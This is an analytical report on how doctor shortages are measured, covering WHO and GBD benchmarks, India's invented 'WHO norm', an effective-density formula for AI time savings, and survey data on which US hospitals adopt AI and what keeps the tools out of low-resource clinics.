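The Global Burden of Disease collaborators estimate that the world needs 7.1 million more doctors, over four times WHO's estimate. Much of the difference comes from the benchmark. WHO's 2016 calculation works out at about 1.3 doctors per 1,000 people. The collaborators used 2.38 per 1,000, the lowest density at which countries reach 80 out of 100 on an index of health coverage, according to ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short*. Both figures measure need rather than demand.

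Uneven distribution also adds to the shortage. In 2013 the world had 9.8 million doctors, more than the 8.9 million it needed by WHO's standard, but it was still 2.6 million short because extra doctors in one country don't treat patients in another. High-income countries now have one health worker (a doctor, nurse, midwife, dentist or pharmacist) for every 64 people, while low-income countries have one for every 621.

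### What a doctor-to-population ratio counts

Countries count doctors in different ways. OECD's *Indicator overview* compares countries by practising doctors. OECD's *Professionally active physicians* (2025) also counts doctors in management, research and public health. The number of licensed doctors is broader still. OECD's *Physicians licensed to practice* notes that Czechia takes this number from its medical chamber, whose register includes retired doctors.

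India has no live register of practising doctors, according to FactChecker's *Has India Really Achieved WHO Recommended Doctor-Population Ratio?*. The government therefore assumes that 80% of registered doctors practise and that the other 20% have died, retired, emigrated, stopped working or never started.

WHO bases its doctor counts on household surveys, censuses and administrative records, and warns in *The Global Health Observatory* that their coverage and quality vary considerably between countries. The Global Burden of Disease collaborators try to correct for this by adjusting administrative records against surveys in which people report whether they currently work as doctors. Their estimates are still uncertain, and for Kenya they give 0.30 doctors per 1,000 people, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.66. Software that freed a tenth of Kenyan doctors' time would have an effect far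 smaller than this uncertainty.

A national average also doesn't show where doctors work. Health workers tend to concentrate in cities, according to Our World in Data's *Medical doctors per 1,000 people*. If a country of 10 million people has 3,000 doctors, and half of them work in a capital of one million, the national density is 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, but the capital has 1.5 and the rest of the country has 0.17. A tool that saves time in the capital's hospitals does little for people elsewhere.

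The ratio also leaves out everyone who diagnoses patients but isn't a doctor. The Global Burden of Disease collaborators count clinical officers as a separate occupation, so Kenya's ratio of 0.30 excludes the clinical officers who used AI Consult in Nairobi.

### The norm that WHO never set

Indian officials have often measured the country against a "WHO norm" of one doctor per 1,000 people. The India Forum's *A Costly Number is Behind India's Medical Education Woes* (2025), by the historian of medicine Kiran Kumbar, traces the figure and finds that WHO never recommended it.

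Indian planners used to set lower targets for the number of doctors. In the mid-1940s, when India had one doctor for every 6,300 people, a government committee proposed one for every 2,000 by 1971. It would have preferred Britain's ratio of one per 1,000 but thought this unachievable. By the early 1990s India had one doctor for every 2,300 people, and policy experts considered that enough or even too many.

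In 2011 the Medical Council of India, which regulated medical training, set a target of one doctor per 1,000 people by 2031. A few months later, a government expert group on health coverage wrote, without giving a source, that India was far from "the WHO norms of one doctor per 1,000 population". The same group had correctly cited WHO's threshold at the time, 2.28 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000. Kumbar suspects that the group took a share of that figure for doctors and treated the result as WHO's own number.

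In 2019 the health ministry used the supposed norm in a written answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2019), and reported that India fell short of it. In 2022 the ministry announced that India had beaten it. Most of the improvement came from counting 565,000 practitioners of traditional medicine and homeopathy as doctors. The table's ratios for all registered doctors in 2019 and for conventional doctors in 2022 are calculated from the ministry's figures.

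| Who counts as a doctor | Number | People per doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All registered doctors, 2019 | 1.16 million | 1,165 |
| 80% of registered doctors, 2019 | 0.93 million | 1,456 |
| 80% of registered doctors, 2022 | 1.05 million | about 1,280 |
| The same, plus traditional practitioners, 2022 | 1.61 million | 834 |

The target contributed to an increase in India's medical colleges from 314 in 2011 to 780 in July 2025. Kumbar argues that the number of good teachers has hardly grown and that many of the new graduates may not find work. The expansion continued after India reached the target, and a member of the government's planning body now wants three doctors per 1,000 people by 2040.

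### WHO's actual benchmark

WHO's benchmark of 4.45 per 1,000 people covers doctors, nurses and midwives, with no separate figure for doctors. WHO's analysts rejected two other methods because they covered too few services or countries. One was based on how many women receive antenatal care and gave 2.97. The other was based on the 20 countries that achieved the most with the fewest staff and gave 2.56. The International Labour Organization, which starts from social protection rather than health services, estimated 4.1.

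Whether a country counts as having a shortage depends on the benchmark. The table uses the Global Burden of Disease collaborators' estimates for 2023, all of which are uncertain.

| Per 1,000 people | Doctors | Nurses and midwives | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 3.65 | 12.58 | 16.23 |
| South Africa | 0.96 | 6.01 | 6.97 |
| Indonesia | 0.66 | 4.31 | 4.97 |
| Viet Nam | 1.16 | 2.84 | 4.00 |
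| Kenya | 0.30 | 2.08 | 2.38 |

South Africa and Indonesia meet WHO's benchmark but have fewer than one doctor per 1,000 people. Viet Nam misses the benchmark despite having more than one doctor per 1,000, and Kenya falls short on both measures. A government that looked only at doctor numbers might buy software for doctors when it has a larger shortage of nurses.

### Effective doctor density

Effective doctor density shows how much a time-saving tool could add to a country's supply of doctors. It adjusts physician density for the share of doctors' time that the tool frees:

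effective doctor density = D / (1 − f)

where D is physician density and f is the share of time freed. If a visit that took ten minutes now takes nine, f is 10%, and a doctor can see 10/9 as many patients in the same hours. The formula assumes that doctors spend all the freed time on further patients and that the tool shortens those visits too. Doctors often use the time for other things, so the result is an upper limit.

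Freeing 10% of doctors' time is like adding 33 doctors per million people in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 300 per million, and 433 in the average OECD country, which has 3,900. The gain is 13 times as large in the OECD country because it already has 13 times as many doctors per person.

To reach a target density T, a country has to free a share of

f = 1 − D / T

The table applies this to Mexico, which has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people according to the OECD, and to sub-Saharan Africa.

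| Starting density | Target | Share of doctors' time to free |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2.7 | OECD average, 3.9 | 31% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 0.3 | India's supposed norm, 1 | 70% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 0.3 | Global Burden of Disease minimum, 2.38 | 87% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 0.3 | OECD average, 3.9 | 92% |

Cutting visit time by 92% would shorten a 15-minute visit to about 70 seconds. No measured saving is nearly that large. The PreA chatbot freed about 11% of a specialist's shift in China, and replacing one reader with AI would free 4.5% of Norwegian breast radiologists' time.

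Even Mexico's 31% would be very hard to reach. Langlotz projects that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33%, but f covers all doctors' time. If radiologists make up 5% of a country's doctors, a 33% cut in their hours would save less than 2% of all doctors' time.

Other changes could add as much to doctors' working time as a good diagnostic tool. WHO's regional office for Africa estimates that absenteeism costs up to 20% of the wage bill for health workers. If doctors miss a fifth of their paid hours, halving their absences would raise the hours they work by 12.5%, slightly more than the gain from a tool that frees 10% of their time. Emigration causes a similar loss. At least one in ten of the region's doctors and nurses works abroad, according to Ghana News Agency, and 46% of health workers in the region say they intend to leave.

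### Helping other health workers diagnose

Where doctors are this scarce, software could add more by helping other health workers diagnose than by saving doctors' time. For every 1,000 people, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors, 1.7 nurses and midwives, and one community health worker. If nurses and midwives spent a tenth of their time diagnosing patients with the help of software, they would supply as many hours as 0.17 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 0.03 from freeing a tenth of doctors' time.

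African health workers diagnose 62% of cases correctly and treat only 40% of those cases appropriately, according to WHO's African office, so only about a quarter of patients get both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. If software raised correct diagnoses to 80% and the treatment rate stayed the same, that share would rise only to about a third, so a tool would need to improve treatment as well as diagnosis.

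Whether software can do this is still uncertain. The randomised trial in Kenya showed no clear benefit to patients, and the LLM's advice in Nigeria barely reduced errors. The work also takes staff time, which is scarce, as nurses and midwives made up about half of the global health worker shortage in 2013. Community health workers could take on some of the work, but only 28 of the 54 countries that gave WHO data on this employ any on a salary.

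For some diseases, software can also clear patients without any clinician, which extends care to people who have no doctor.

### Which American hospitals use AI

If shortages drove adoption, hospitals in places with few doctors would use AI more than other hospitals. The best data come from annual surveys of American hospitals, which distinguish predictive AI, used to estimate risks such as sepsis, from generative AI, used to write text. Many of the uses surveyed are administrative, so the figures describe AI in general rather than diagnostic assistants.

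The figures for predictive AI in 2024 come from the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap*, and those for generative AI come from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Both sources count only software built into the hospital's electronic records.

| Hospitals using it in 2024 | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
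|---|---|---|
| Rural | 56% | 25% |
| Urban | 81% | 36% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 39% |
| Critical access hospitals | 50% | 24% |
| All other hospitals | 80% | 35% |

Critical access hospitals are small and typically at least 35 miles from the next hospital. They have the most difficulty replacing a missing doctor, and they use AI less than other hospitals.

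Hospitals in more remote counties are also less likely to use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Use of AI in the Health Care Workplace* (2025) reports that 43.9% of hospitals in metropolitan counties used some form of AI in 2023, compared with 28.1% in neighbouring counties and 17.7% in counties farther away. After adjusting for hospital size and type of owner, the odds of using AI were still 66% lower in the farthest counties than in metropolitan ones. The survey asked about tasks such as scheduling staff and predicting demand, and fewer than half of hospitals responded.

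*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, by Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), covers 2,203 hospitals in 2025, of which 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. The 77% includes software outside the electronic health record, which the 2024 survey left out. Inside the record, the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The share using predictive AI inside the record appears to have fallen from 71% to 57%. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off that much software, so the two surveys probably measured its use differently.

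In 2025, the most common use of AI was drafting notes from recorded visits, which 73% of hospitals did. Fewer used it for tasks closer to diagnosis. About 55% used it to help interpret images, 54% for clinical decision support and 41% to recommend treatments.

Richwine and colleagues then estimated how much the chance of using AI differs with each hospital characteristic when the others are equal. The table shows these differences in percentage points.

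| Hospital | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| In a group, compared with independent | +24 | +16 |
| Uses Epic, the leading electronic record system, compared with others | +21 | +20 |
| Profit margin in the top fifth, compared with the rest | +13 | +11 |
| Critical access, compared with others | −8 | −3 (could be chance) |
| In the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with the rest | −6 | −6 |
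| Urban, compared with rural | 0 | −2 (could be chance) |

Rural hospitals were as likely to use AI as urban hospitals that were otherwise similar. A smaller share of rural hospitals use it overall because they more often lack features associated with adoption, such as a parent group or a good profit margin. Help with money and record systems may therefore do more to increase adoption than a programme aimed at rural areas as such. Whatever the cause, rural patients' local hospitals are still less likely to have the software.

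*AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* directly compares adoption with local need, using 2023 data on 3,092 hospitals. It finds that adoption is clustered in certain regions, that the factors behind it differ between regions, and that more than 67% of it is out of line with needs such as shortages of health professionals. The 67% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most hospitals are in well-served areas, most adoption would take place there even if hospitals ignored local need.

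None of these surveys shows that scarcity attracts AI. Hospitals with money, a parent group and a suitable record system have adopted it first.

Evidence from other countries is thinner and comes mostly from surveys of doctors. In a mid-2024 survey of 1,049 physicians from 50 countries and territories, fewer than three in ten had used AI tools in healthcare. Those whose institution had bought such tools were far more likely to use them, while age and gender made less difference. Whether an employer provides the software seems to matter more than a doctor's enthusiasm for it. Use has probably grown since the survey, as it has in American hospitals.

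### What keeps the tools out

Many tools, including AI Consult, need an electronic record. In a clinic that uses paper records, entering the data could take more time than the tool saves.

Even hospitals with electronic records depend on the company that supplies those records. American hospitals that used AI from their record supplier had on average 2.5 more uses for AI than those that did not. Richwine and colleagues suggest that standard ways of connecting outside software to the record would give hospitals more choice.

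Tools that use little data from the patient's record spread more easily. An AI scribe works mainly from a recording of the visit, which may be why small remote hospitals lag less in generative AI than in predictive AI. Tools that read eye photographs or chest X-rays also need little from the record, but the clinic must have the camera or X-ray machine.

AI Consult relies on a remote model, so a clinic where the internet often fails would get its advice late or not at all. Results from Penda's clinics in and around Nairobi may therefore not carry over to remote areas.

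Money affects all of these. Mexico spends $1,588 per person on health each year, compared with an OECD average of almost $6,000, and low-income countries spend far less than Mexico. According to WHO, only about 5% of development aid for health goes to the workforce, and over two-fifths of that pays for short-term training.

Hospitals also need people who can test the software on their own patients. In Everson and colleagues' survey, about a third of American hospitals with predictive AI had not checked most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitored them after installation. A clinic with no technical staff would find this even harder.

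The hardest obstacle to overcome is the lack of specialists to treat the patients a tool finds. A district of 100,000 people with 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people has 30 doctors of all kinds. Suppose 3,000 people there have diabetes and all take an automated eye test. If the software refers a third of them, as it did in Rwanda, 1,000 people will need to see an eye specialist. Specialists in the Bangladeshi trial completed about 3.4 visits an hour on days without AI results. At that rate, one specialist would need about 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work, to see these patients, and the district may not have an eye specialist at all.

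### Programmes to close the gap

In the United States, Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could support AI in critical access and other rural hospitals. The Health AI Partnership, a network of health organisations, helps members with fewer resources choose and test tools. Neither guarantees that a hospital will have staff to act on what the software finds.

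African governments are prioritising staffing. Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035* describes an agenda under which 70% of countries should have agreed staffing norms by 2035, and 80% should have workforce strategies or investment plans that follow it. WHO has also helped 45 countries plan and pay for their health workforce.

The formula for effective density gives a rough estimate of how much time software would have to free to match these plans. The WHO African region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, so three million more would be an increase of 52%. A tool would have to free 34% of every health worker's time to add as many hours. Hiring the 943,000 trained people who had no job that year would add at least 16% to the workforce, which is equivalent to freeing about 14% of every health worker's time.
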